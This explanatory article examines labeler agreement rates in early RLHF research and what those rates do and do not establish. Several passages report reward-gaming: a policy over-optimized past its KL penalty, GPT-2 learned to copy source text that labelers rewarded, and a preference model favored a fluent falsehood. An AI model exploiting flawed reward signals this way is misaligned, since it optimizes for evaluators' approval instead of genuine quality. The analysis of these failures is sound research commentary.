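# Labeler agreement figures in the early RLHF papers and what they established

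## What a preference label is and how agreement between labelers is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. RLHF uses human judgments instead, most often comparisons in which a person picks the better of two outputs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of the idea to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning a goal from preferences between behaviors instead of from numerical rewards.

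Between 2019 and 2022, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic applied the method to language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words come next. They also reported how often labelers agreed with each other or with the companies' researchers. Three of these percentages became well known: 77% for OpenAI's work on summaries, 73% for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, and 63% for Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue. Readers have often compared them, although they do not all measure the same thing.

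### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues paid people, called labelers, to read a Reddit post and two candidate summaries and choose the better summary. Each judgment is a comparison, and the recorded choice is the preference label. The researchers then trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. Finally, they trained the policy, the language model that writes the summaries, to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

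The reward model takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. The gap between the numbers for two summaries gives the predicted probability that a labeler prefers one of them:

P(labeler picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two texts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring text to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model is trained only on the texts and the labels, so when a labeler picks the worse summary, training raises that summary's score, and only other labels on similar texts can lower it again.

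In the last step, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward summaries that score well. The researchers subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the penalty was too weak, predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell.

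The form of the comparison varies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four outputs and asked them to pick the best. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had labelers hold conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. They call their labelers crowdworkers and their reward model a preference model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model, so questions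 about label quality apply to them too.

### One label per comparison

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and the training set took thousands of labeler hours. They usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Ouyang and colleagues mostly did the same and gave cost as the reason. A budget of 60,000 judgments can cover 60,000 different comparisons with one label each, or 20,000 with three labels each. Covering more comparisons is appealing because the reward model has to generalize across many kinds of text, and labeling mistakes partly cancel out unless they all lean the same way.

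A single label doesn't show whether other labelers would agree with it, so researchers need more than one person to label some of the same items. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. In Anthropic's setup, the labeler was also the person holding the conversation, so the researchers checked agreement afterwards, on about 320 examples.

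An agreement figure is an estimate from a small sample, so it has sampling error. For a true rate p and n independent comparisons, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 2.3 with 400. The choice of comparisons matters at least as much. In the 2020 summarization work, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labeler's skill and how much the two summaries differed in quality. The same labelers would have had a different agreement rate on a sample with mostly easy pairs.

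### Agreement rates, and who is agreeing with whom

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice, and its meaning depends on who those two people are.

Inter-labeler agreement is the rate at which two labelers give the same label to the same comparison, so it estimates how often a different labeler would have produced the same label. If the rate is low, much of the dataset depends on which labeler received each comparison. A high rate means the labels are reproducible, which is useful, but labelers who share a bias can still agree on bad labels.

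Labeler-researcher agreement measures how well labelers have picked up the judgment of the people who designed the task, so it is useful for training and managing them. Stiennon and colleagues kept new labelers only if they passed a minimum threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

Agreement between researchers shows how well defined the task is even for the people who wrote the instructions. Ziegler and colleagues, choosing the best of four outputs, agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time. They attributed this to queries without "unambiguous ground truth", especially where the outputs were very similar. When researchers disagree that often, a labeler who disagrees with one of them has not necessarily misunderstood the task. The rate at which labelers agree with researchers is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which researchers agree with each other.

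The agreement rate also depends on how comparisons are counted. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, and ignored how strongly each person felt about the rest. People are most likely to be indifferent when the options are close, so excluding those comparisons probably raises the rate somewhat.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random between two options will agree half the time. With four options they will agree a quarter of the time. This is chance agreement, and it explains why 60% is a respectable rate for a choice among four and a poor one for a choice between two. Kappa puts the two cases on one scale:

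kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two labelers judge the same ten pairs:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| Labeler 2 | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B | B | B |

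The two labelers differ on comparisons 2, 6 and 9 out of ten, so their agreement rate is 70%. Guessing would produce five matches on average, so they had two more matches than chance, out of a possible five more. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. With four options instead of two, the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of (0.7 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

Statisticians have several versions of this correction. The best known, Cohen's kappa, calculates chance agreement from how often each person used each option. In the example, chance agreement is again 50%, because Labeler 1 chose A half the time. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, survey the alternatives and their assumptions. They lean toward measures that can count some disagreements as worse than others, but concede that the resulting values are harder to interpret. The choice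 of version matters less than usual for preference comparisons, because which output appears as A is arbitrary, so labelers should pick A and B about equally often. The well-known RLHF figures are raw percentages, so the reader has to supply the chance level.

### What a correct label would be

Agreement compares one person's labels with another's. Label accuracy is the share of labels that match an answer key, a standard set independently of the labelers that determines which option is right. An answer key is easy to get for photographs of cats and dogs. For a preference between two summaries, someone must first decide what the key should contain, and there are at least three candidates.

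One way to score labelers is to compare their choices with the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues called the rate at which the two matched "labeler accuracy", which fits their definition of the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgment. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a labeler's score depends partly on which researcher they are compared with. Stiennon and colleagues also cautioned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about good behavior.

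A label might instead be correct if it matches what the intended users would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, and acknowledged that the labelers could guess wrong because they were not the writers. Under this definition, only the users know which label is correct.

The last possible standard is factual accuracy. A summary can misreport the post, and an answer can be false, regardless of what researchers or users prefer.

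*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a related distinction between labels that extend the designers' judgment, labels that serve as evidence (about facts, or about what a community believes or prefers), and labels that carry authority because the labelers represent the public. Coyne places the three OpenAI papers in the first group and Anthropic's in the second. In the third group, there is no outside standard by which a label could be wrong. Coyne considers agreement rates a sensible check when labelers are tracking the designers' views or the facts, but a misplaced one when they represent a population. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, two labelers drawn at random from those users will agree on a short-against-long pair 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, even though neither has made a mistake.

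When exactly one of two replies is factually right, a disagreement between labelers proves that one label is wrong, but both labels can be wrong when they agree. Coyne takes agreement to suggest that labelers are converging on a real standard, which follows only if they tend to err independently. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. One reply is "Canberra." The other explains in two well-written sentences that Sydney has been the seat of national government since federation. Two labelers who don't know the answer, and don't look it up, both choose the longer reply. Their agreement rate is 100% and their accuracy is zero. If a researcher makes the same mistake, labeler-researcher agreement is perfect too.

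Bai and colleagues found that one of their preference models, trained on labelers' choices, strongly favored a fluent but wrong reply over one that admitted to not knowing the answer. The question came from an evaluation set and asked how US presidential elections work. Humans had written both replies. The favored one was detailed but put the total number of electors at 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win, out of 538. This is not direct evidence about the labelers, who had compared only model-written text, and the researchers suggest that the unfamiliar style may explain the model's preference. However, they also found that labelers, who were told that lying isn't helpful but weren't expected to do much fact-checking, often preferred replies containing links that did not work.

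### The headline figures

The table lists the main agreement rates by pairing. The 2019 rows are for summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several outputs at once, and its rates probably measure agreement on the pairs of outputs within those rankings, in which case chance agreement is 50%. Held-out labelers judged InstructGPT's outputs but produced none of its training data.

| Paper | Year | Pairing | Options | Agreement rate |
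|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Two labelers | 4 | 46% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Labeler and researcher | 4 | 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Two researchers | 4 | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Labeler and researcher | 2 | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Two researchers | 2 | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Two training labelers | 2 (pairs from rankings) | 72.6% |
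| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Two held-out labelers | 2 (pairs from rankings) | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Labeler and researcher | 2 | about 63% |

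## OpenAI's 2019 experiments: low agreement and summaries that copied the text

Ziegler and colleagues reported the lowest agreement rates of the early papers and described in detail how training on the labels went wrong. They used human choices to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone (the sentiment task) or with vivid physical description. The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

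*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that after 5,000 comparisons on each style task, labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, after which labelers preferred the model's summaries to ones that people had written. But the researchers found that the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the text.

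### How the researchers collected and checked the labels

Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the labelers, who chose the best of four outputs. The researchers had first tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model's outputs changed.

Scale handled quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, and where several of them agreed on a query, it used their answer as a benchmark. It then mixed benchmark queries in with the ordinary ones and removed freelancers who did badly on the benchmarks. Freelancers stayed on the project mainly by matching the trusted labelers. The researchers conveyed their own judgment through instructions, examples and occasional checks against a few of their own labels. If the trusted labelers had a habit that the researchers didn't share, this filter would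 have tended to spread it to the freelancers.

The summarization labels also had to arrive quickly. Labelers judged outputs from the current policy while it was still training, typically within about 30 minutes of the model producing them. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of their labels could already have affected the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had ended.

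OpenAI's researchers checked agreement after the fact, and only for sentiment and TL;DR. They sampled 100 of the queries that five labelers had answered, and two authors labeled each one.

| Pairing | Sentiment: agreement | Sentiment: kappa | TL;DR: agreement | TL;DR: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 |
| Author and labeler | 44 ± 5% | 0.25 | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 |
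| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 |

The margins look like single standard errors, because a rate of 62% on 100 comparisons has a standard error of 4.9 points. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labels contained a significant amount of signal but were lower in quality than their own.

The task was ambiguous partly because each of the four summaries often had some flaw, and labelers had to decide which flaw mattered most. Averaging more labels would not remove all of this difficulty. The researchers suggested instead asking labelers to describe or correct a summary's problems. Two labelers who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

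### The main text and the table disagree

Ziegler and colleagues write in the main text that they agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on TL;DR. The appendix table instead lists those figures as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other, and gives the author-labeler rates as 44% on sentiment and 38% on TL;DR.

The table is probably right. It gives all three pairings with their margins, and the two figures in the text match its row for pairs of labelers, so someone most likely copied them from the wrong row. The paper also has a smaller mismatch in the accuracy of the copied summaries. The text gives 90% and 95%, but the counts in the table, 26 and 29 out of 30, come to 87% and 97%. The agreement error seems to have survived revision, since Kaufmann and colleagues cite the paper with a 2020 date and repeat 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and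 labelers. OpenAI's announcement contains no agreement rates that could resolve the discrepancy.

If the paper's text is correct, labelers agreed with the authors more on summaries than on sentiment, but if the table is correct, they agreed less on summaries. Summaries were also the task where the authors ended up rejecting the labelers' preferences.

### What the summarization model learned

The table below shows how often each kind of summary used a whole sentence from the source, and how many of 30 summaries the authors judged accurate, meaning the source supported every statement. "Supervised" models learned by imitating human-written summaries.

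| Summaries from | Copied sentences: TL;DR | Copied sentences: news | Accurate: TL;DR | Accurate: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| GPT-2 trained on comparisons | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Supervised model, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

After training on comparisons, a model that had rarely copied wrote summaries that were almost entirely copied text. The copying was selective, since on TL;DR the summaries opened with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

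Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones. The researchers showed them summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset and took the majority vote of three labelers on each. The model won on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Simply taking the first three sentences of the text did even better, beating the human-written summaries on 97% of posts and 89% of articles. This much cruder method also beat the copying model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

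A 96% win rate by majority vote means individual labelers were fairly consistent. If every labeler were equally likely to choose the model's summary on every post, that probability would have to be about 88%, and two labelers would agree on about 79% of the pairs. When choosing among four outputs from the untrained model, they had agreed 46% of the time. Even allowing for the easier choice between two options, the labelers seem to have agreed most on a judgment that the researchers thought was wrong.

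The copied summaries were usually accurate, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made their summaries false. The samples of 30 are small, but the gap on TL;DR between 26 accurate summaries and 8 or 11 is too large to be chance. The researchers still objected to the copying because they wanted accurate summaries that also captured the overall message, and in their own reading the human-written ones did this better.

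### Why the labelers may have preferred copies

The instructions partly explain the copying. The researchers asked for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. They told labelers to penalize information that wasn't in the text, but did not tell them to penalize copying. When the untrained model copied a sentence, the result was accurate, so labelers had good reason to choose it. Training then made copying more common, and because labelers were judging the current policy's outputs, later queries contained more copies.

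Ziegler and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because labelers looking for accuracy had no obvious reason to reject accurate summaries written by people. They suspected that labelers who wanted to work fast were following a rule that OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it," since copying is quick to check. They inferred this from the results and published no timing data, labeler explanations or experiment showing that labelers used the rule.

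Later evidence supports the suspicion for Reddit posts more than for news. Stiennon and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, trained their labelers much more closely. Those labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, rating them 6.23 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.54 for the summaries. Length explained much of the gap, since the copied text was about 50% longer, but a small advantage remained after adjusting for it.

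The researchers then read a sample of 143 of these judgments and examined the 20 where labelers had favored the copied text by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The team concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. At least for the news articles, that conflicts with the 2019 view that the human-written summaries were accurate and better, so some of the labelers' apparent carelessness in 2019 may have been good judgment.

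On Reddit posts, though, simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labelers, whereas in 2019 it had beaten the posters' own summaries almost every time. The 2020 labelers were better trained and judged similar material, so this difference is what one would expect if the earlier labelers had been taking a shortcut. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2020 team also kept only posts whose human-written summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths.

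Summary length could have influenced labelers' ratings in 2019 too. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) recommends checking whether ratings rise with word count, since labelers may reward completeness and overlook how well a summary condenses the text. Ziegler and colleagues did not publish such a check. Hagendorff and Fabi also recommend measuring agreement among researchers, among labelers, and between the two groups. The 2019 appendix already reports all three, although Hagendorff and Fabi cite only the 60% agreement between authors.

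### Whether the agreement rates show a shared shortcut

If labelers shared a rule that the authors did not use, they should agree with each other more than with the authors. On TL;DR, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the authors 38% of the time. On sentiment, where copying was not an issue, they agreed with each other less often (38%) than with the authors (44%). The eight-point gap on TL;DR is weak evidence on its own. Its standard error is about 5.4 points if the two rates are treated as independent, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

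A more sensitive test also uses the authors' agreement with each other. Suppose that every query has one best answer, that labelers and authors are both looking for it, and that labelers just miss it more often, with misses spread evenly over the other three options. Suppose also that the same queries are hard for everyone. The kappa between an author and a labeler should then equal the square root of the product of the other two kappas:

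kappa(author, labeler) = √(kappa(two authors) × kappa(two labelers))

For sentiment this gives √(0.49 × 0.17) = 0.29, or 47% agreement. The observed rate was 44%, well within the margin, so the sentiment labels look like a less careful version of the authors' own. For TL;DR the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.28) = 0.37, or about 52% agreement, but the observed rate was 38%. That shortfall is roughly two and a half standard errors, counting the uncertainty in all three rates, and carelessness alone does not explain it well. The TL;DR labelers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the authors'. The calculation cannot show which standard was better, and it rests on 100 queries and two authors.

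It is harder to establish whether that standard was copying, because the researchers restricted the 100 queries to outputs of the untrained model, and only about 4% of that model's sentences on TL;DR came straight from the post. If each summary had three sentences and the copied ones were spread evenly, only about a third of the queries would have contained at least one copied sentence. On such a sample, a copying rule that some labelers followed could have raised their agreement by several points, but so could a preference for longer summaries or a convention passed down from Scale's trusted labelers.

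The researchers never measured agreement on the later outputs, which were full of copied sentences, or on the news articles, where copying was most extreme. The figures therefore apply only to labels from the start of training, before the copying had developed.

The experiments also show that agreement between labelers can reveal little about the outcome of training. Labelers agreed less on sentiment than on TL;DR, yet the researchers were satisfied with the sentiment model and not with the summaries. A preference that labelers share doesn't average out the way random disagreement does, and the policy learns to satisfy it.

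### Evaluation by the same labelers

The 96% win rate over human-written summaries is weak evidence that the model's summaries were good, because the labelers who judged the finished models came from the same Scale workforce that had supplied the training labels and worked from the same instructions. If labelers prefer copied text, their training labels reward the model for copying, and labelers with the same preference then favor its summaries in the final comparison. Ziegler and colleagues warned that success in such a test shows that the reward model and policy have fitted the labelers' judgments, but "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about."

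The same caution applies to the 88% and 86% on the style tasks, although labelers and researchers are less likely to interpret "choose the happiest continuation" differently. The researchers discovered the copying through a mechanical count of repeated sentences and their own reading. In its next summarization project, OpenAI responded by collecting labels in batches and staying in closer contact with labelers. During the 2019 experiments, the researchers had routinely judged outputs themselves, but they were uneasy about publishing those results, and the only ones in the paper are the accuracy counts on 30 texts per dataset.

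## OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper: 77% agreement with the researchers

When OpenAI returned to summarization in 2020, it put much of its effort into the labelers. Its announcement of the results, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the earlier labelers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, taught them to judge summaries as the researchers would, and kept checking whether they did. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

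### How the researchers trained and selected labelers

Stiennon and colleagues began by doing many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same task and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence (whether it represents the post well), clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They give no firm rule for trading one quality against another. The researchers told labelers they would learn that "through practice and feedback on our website."

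The feedback started in a paid training stage. New labelers judged a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not advance past this stage.

In the main work, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. After reading the post, they marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Labelers had some questions in common, so the researchers could compare their answers and show them where they differed. The researchers also labeled some comparisons themselves from time to time to check how often each labeler agreed with them, and they fired the lowest performers. Labelers could ask questions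 in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on video calls. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which weakened the incentive to rush.

Opinions differed on how much credit this process deserved. One reviewer of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), doubted that close contact with labelers counted as a contribution. Another thought the comparison between labelers' and researchers' agreement rates was useful for calibrating label quality. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, considered the process good practice that anyone experienced in annotation would recognize but most researchers could not afford. The 2020 models were also much larger than the 2019 ones, and OpenAI ran no experiment that separated the effect of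 better labels from that of size.

### What the 77% covers

Both headline rates come from pairs of summaries by a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers used these pairs because they had labeled more of them than of any other kind. The table lists the headline rates alongside the others in the paper. Chance agreement is 50% throughout.

| Comparisons | Labeler and researcher | Two labelers | Two researchers |
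|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77 ± 2% | 69 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% |
| Whole training set | 73 ± 3% | 72% | not reported |
| Final evaluation against human-written summaries | 73 ± 3% | 73 ± 2% | not reported |
| Hardest pairs | about 65% (least skilled labelers) | not reported | about 65% |
| Easiest pairs | about 85% (most skilled labelers) | not reported | about 80% |
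| Pairs the researchers had discussed | not applicable | not applicable | about 95% |

The margins are single standard errors. The gap between 77% and 73% is four points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so these data don't show that labelers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other. A 95% interval for the researchers' rate runs from about 65% to 81%. Margins of this size correspond to roughly 440 independent comparisons between labelers and researchers, and only about 120 between researchers. The paper's introduction reverses the order of the two rates, describing labeler-researcher agreement as "nearly as high as" agreement between researchers.

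The 77% figure also comes from a narrow sample. Pairs of summaries from a single supervised model of this size make up at most a fifth of the comparisons that trained the final reward model. Another third compare a supervised model's summary with the one the poster wrote, which is the easiest kind of pair to judge. About 13% compare two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning, which is the hardest kind. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% agreement with researchers across the whole training set, weighting each labeler by the number of labels they contributed. That estimate describes the labels the reward model learned from better than the 77% figure does.

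An appendix table shows that two labelers agreed with each other only 69% of the time on the headline sample, a figure the main text omits. This is more than three standard errors below their 77% agreement with researchers. The square-root formula applied earlier to the 2019 rates gives an expected labeler-researcher rate of 71%, based on the 69% and 73% rates. That is also roughly the highest rate possible when people judge the same pairs independently, yet the observed rate is a little over two standard errors above it. Chance may explain part of the excess. The researchers may also have labeled clearer pairs than usual, or pairs that their better labelers had judged, in which case the three rates describe different sets of comparisons and the differences between them mean little.

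### Agreement as accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. Since the standard was the researchers' own judgment, it is reasonable to call the labelers' agreement with them "labeler accuracy."

Research on annotation supports that reading when all labelers are meant to apply one standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one belief set out in guidelines. It treats agreement as a useful, if noisy, measure of data quality only for prescriptive work. In the paper's experiment, three groups of 20 people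 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement was 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines and 72.5% in a group with only a short definition. OpenAI's labelers were doing prescriptive work, with the researchers' judgment as the standard.

The appendix also has some evidence that the labelers had learned this standard and were not following a shortcut of their own. On the sample behind the headline figure, the majority choice of three or more labelers matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time, plus or minus three points, while a second researcher agreed with that researcher only 73% of the time. The labelers were also, if anything, less drawn to copying, the problem in 2019, than the researchers were. They picked the summary with more copied text 58% of the time, compared with 62% for the researchers.

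However, the labelers saw the researchers' answers in training, had to match them to get the job, and could lose it if they matched them too rarely. The agreement rate therefore shows how well the training and selection worked. It is not independent evidence that the researchers' judgments were good, because the rate would be just as high if the researchers had overlooked something and taught the labelers to overlook it too. Stiennon and colleagues needed independent evidence because they list agreement with researchers among their checks that labelers' preferences "reflect a real quality difference."

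Labelers and researchers may have shared a bias about summary length. On the headline sample, labelers chose the longer summary 54% of the time and researchers 56%. According to OpenAI, the trained models adapted to the labelers' preference for length and wrote summaries as long as the limit allowed. Adjusting for length reduced the larger model's win rate over human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. Because both groups leaned toward longer summaries, comparing their choices can't show whether the extra length was worthwhile.

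The researchers also disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs, which is another problem with using their labels as the standard. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive work as a sign that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. The OpenAI researchers wrote the guidelines and presumably understood them, so either the guidelines left too much open or many pairs were too close to choose between using any guidelines. Stiennon and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty and subjectivity of the comparisons, which is compatible with both explanations.

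Whose judgment should count is also disputed. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, and reserved their caution about researchers' labels for more contested tasks. Hagendorff and Fabi disagree, because summarizing systems could greatly influence how people see the world, and the summaries might leave out some groups' interests. None of the 21 OpenAI labelers who answered a voluntary survey was 60 or older.

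One experiment tested labelers without using the researchers' choices. Some labelers edited existing summaries to improve them, and others compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The second group preferred the edited version about 85% of the time (84.1% in the main text, 85.6% in the appendix). This test assumes that the edits were improvements, but some may have made the summary worse. Labelers preferred 89% of the edits that lengthened a summary but only 76% of those that shortened it. That gap suggests that labelers favored longer summaries, although it may also be harder to improve a summary by cutting.

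nostalgebraist raised an objection that also applies to the 2019 work: the final evaluation seemed to use the same labelers who had supplied the training comparisons. The 73% agreement with researchers on the final evaluation is a partial answer, since the researchers often reached the same verdicts. But they had also taught the labelers what to look for.

### The wedding-dress comparison

Stiennon and colleagues illustrated a hard case with a post from a wedding-planning forum. The writer is anxious about trying on dresses that Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she doesn't know whether she will cry over not having a mother there. She worries about offending her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble with her bridal party because her best friend lives in another state and her sister feels entitled to be maid of honor.

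Summary A reports doubts about whether to try on wedding dresses and about the bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B is a single sentence in which the writer predicts she will break down crying and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

The researchers consider A inaccurate, because the writer never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They consider B entirely accurate but think it misses the essence of the post. B's accuracy is debatable, since it turns something the writer worries about into something she expects. The researchers told labelers to put essence first and accuracy third, which favors A, but also that there are no hard and fast rules. The majority was wrong if the standard is factual accuracy, but the paper doesn't say which summary the researchers thought was better overall.

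Seven people form 21 pairs, and 9 of those pairs agree here, a rate of 43%. With one label per comparison, the dataset would have recorded A or B depending on who received the question. The researchers selected the example from ten comparisons on which labelers were closely divided, so it shows how a disagreement can arise but does not show how common such cases are. Some labelers probably gave more weight to the missing bridal party and others to the invented doubts, so they could have disagreed without any of them being careless.

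### What 95% agreement after discussion could mean

Stiennon and colleagues mention in a single sentence that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. They don't report how many comparisons this covers or how they chose them.

The optimistic reading is that most disagreements were oversights. For example, one researcher might point out that a summary confused the boyfriend with the brother, and the other, who hadn't noticed, would then agree. If so, the researchers shared a standard but sometimes made mistakes in applying it.

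But people also give way to each other in discussions, so agreement afterward doesn't mean the group's judgment has improved. Hagendorff and Fabi urge caution about the 95% for this reason, citing psychological research on conformity that goes back to the 1930s. For a similar reason, Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, requires coders to work independently, without communicating about their coding, if their agreement is to show that other people could reproduce the data. The 95% doesn't meet that condition, so it isn't comparable with the 73%. Strictly, the labelers' own rates may not meet it either, because labelers could discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room.

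Discussion can also create a new standard. Two researchers might settle the wedding-dress case by deciding that an invented detail is worse than a missing one, and apply that rule from then on. Another two might decide the opposite. OpenAI did not publish a test that could distinguish between these explanations, such as having two pairs of researchers discuss the same comparisons separately and checking how often the pairs reach the same answer. A rate near 95% would be good evidence of a common standard, while a rate near 73% would mean that each pair had only reached its own settlement.

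On training comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, about the gain one would expect if labelers made their mistakes independently. This is some evidence, not dependent on discussion, that at least some of the disagreement was ordinary error that more labels could remove.

### Why removing doubtful labels did not help

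Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding the labels least likely to agree with their own did not improve their reward models. For each labeler, they estimated the confidence level above which the labels would match the researchers' 80% of the time on average, and trained reward models without the labels below it. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out labelers with lower agreement rates did not help either.

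The amount of data explains part of this. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so a filter that discarded half the labels would have to raise their average quality enough to offset a loss of about that size. The researchers had also fired their lowest performers by then, so the labelers they tried leaving out were probably not much worse than those they kept.

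Uncertain labels also carry information. When labelers split four to three, their choices push the reward model toward giving the two summaries similar scores, as it should. A model trained only on clear cases learns less about which cases are close. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a later study of summarization, similarly found that reward models were more accurate when their training preferences covered a range of agreement levels.

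The result doesn't show that the discarded labels were correct. The researchers judged each reward model by how well it predicted other labels from the same workforce, and used only high-confidence labels to choose between models. This test would not catch a mistake that most labelers shared.

### How closely the reward model matched people

Labelers' agreement with each other is also a benchmark for the reward model. If two labelers agree on 70% of pairs, a model that predicts an individual labeler's choice 70% of the time does about as well as another labeler would. The table gives rates for the larger reward model, which had 6.7 billion parameters. Each row uses pairs of summaries from a single model, so differences between models don't make the choice easier.

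| Source of both summaries | Two labelers | Labeler and reward model | Labeler and majority of other labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion supervised model, Reddit | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
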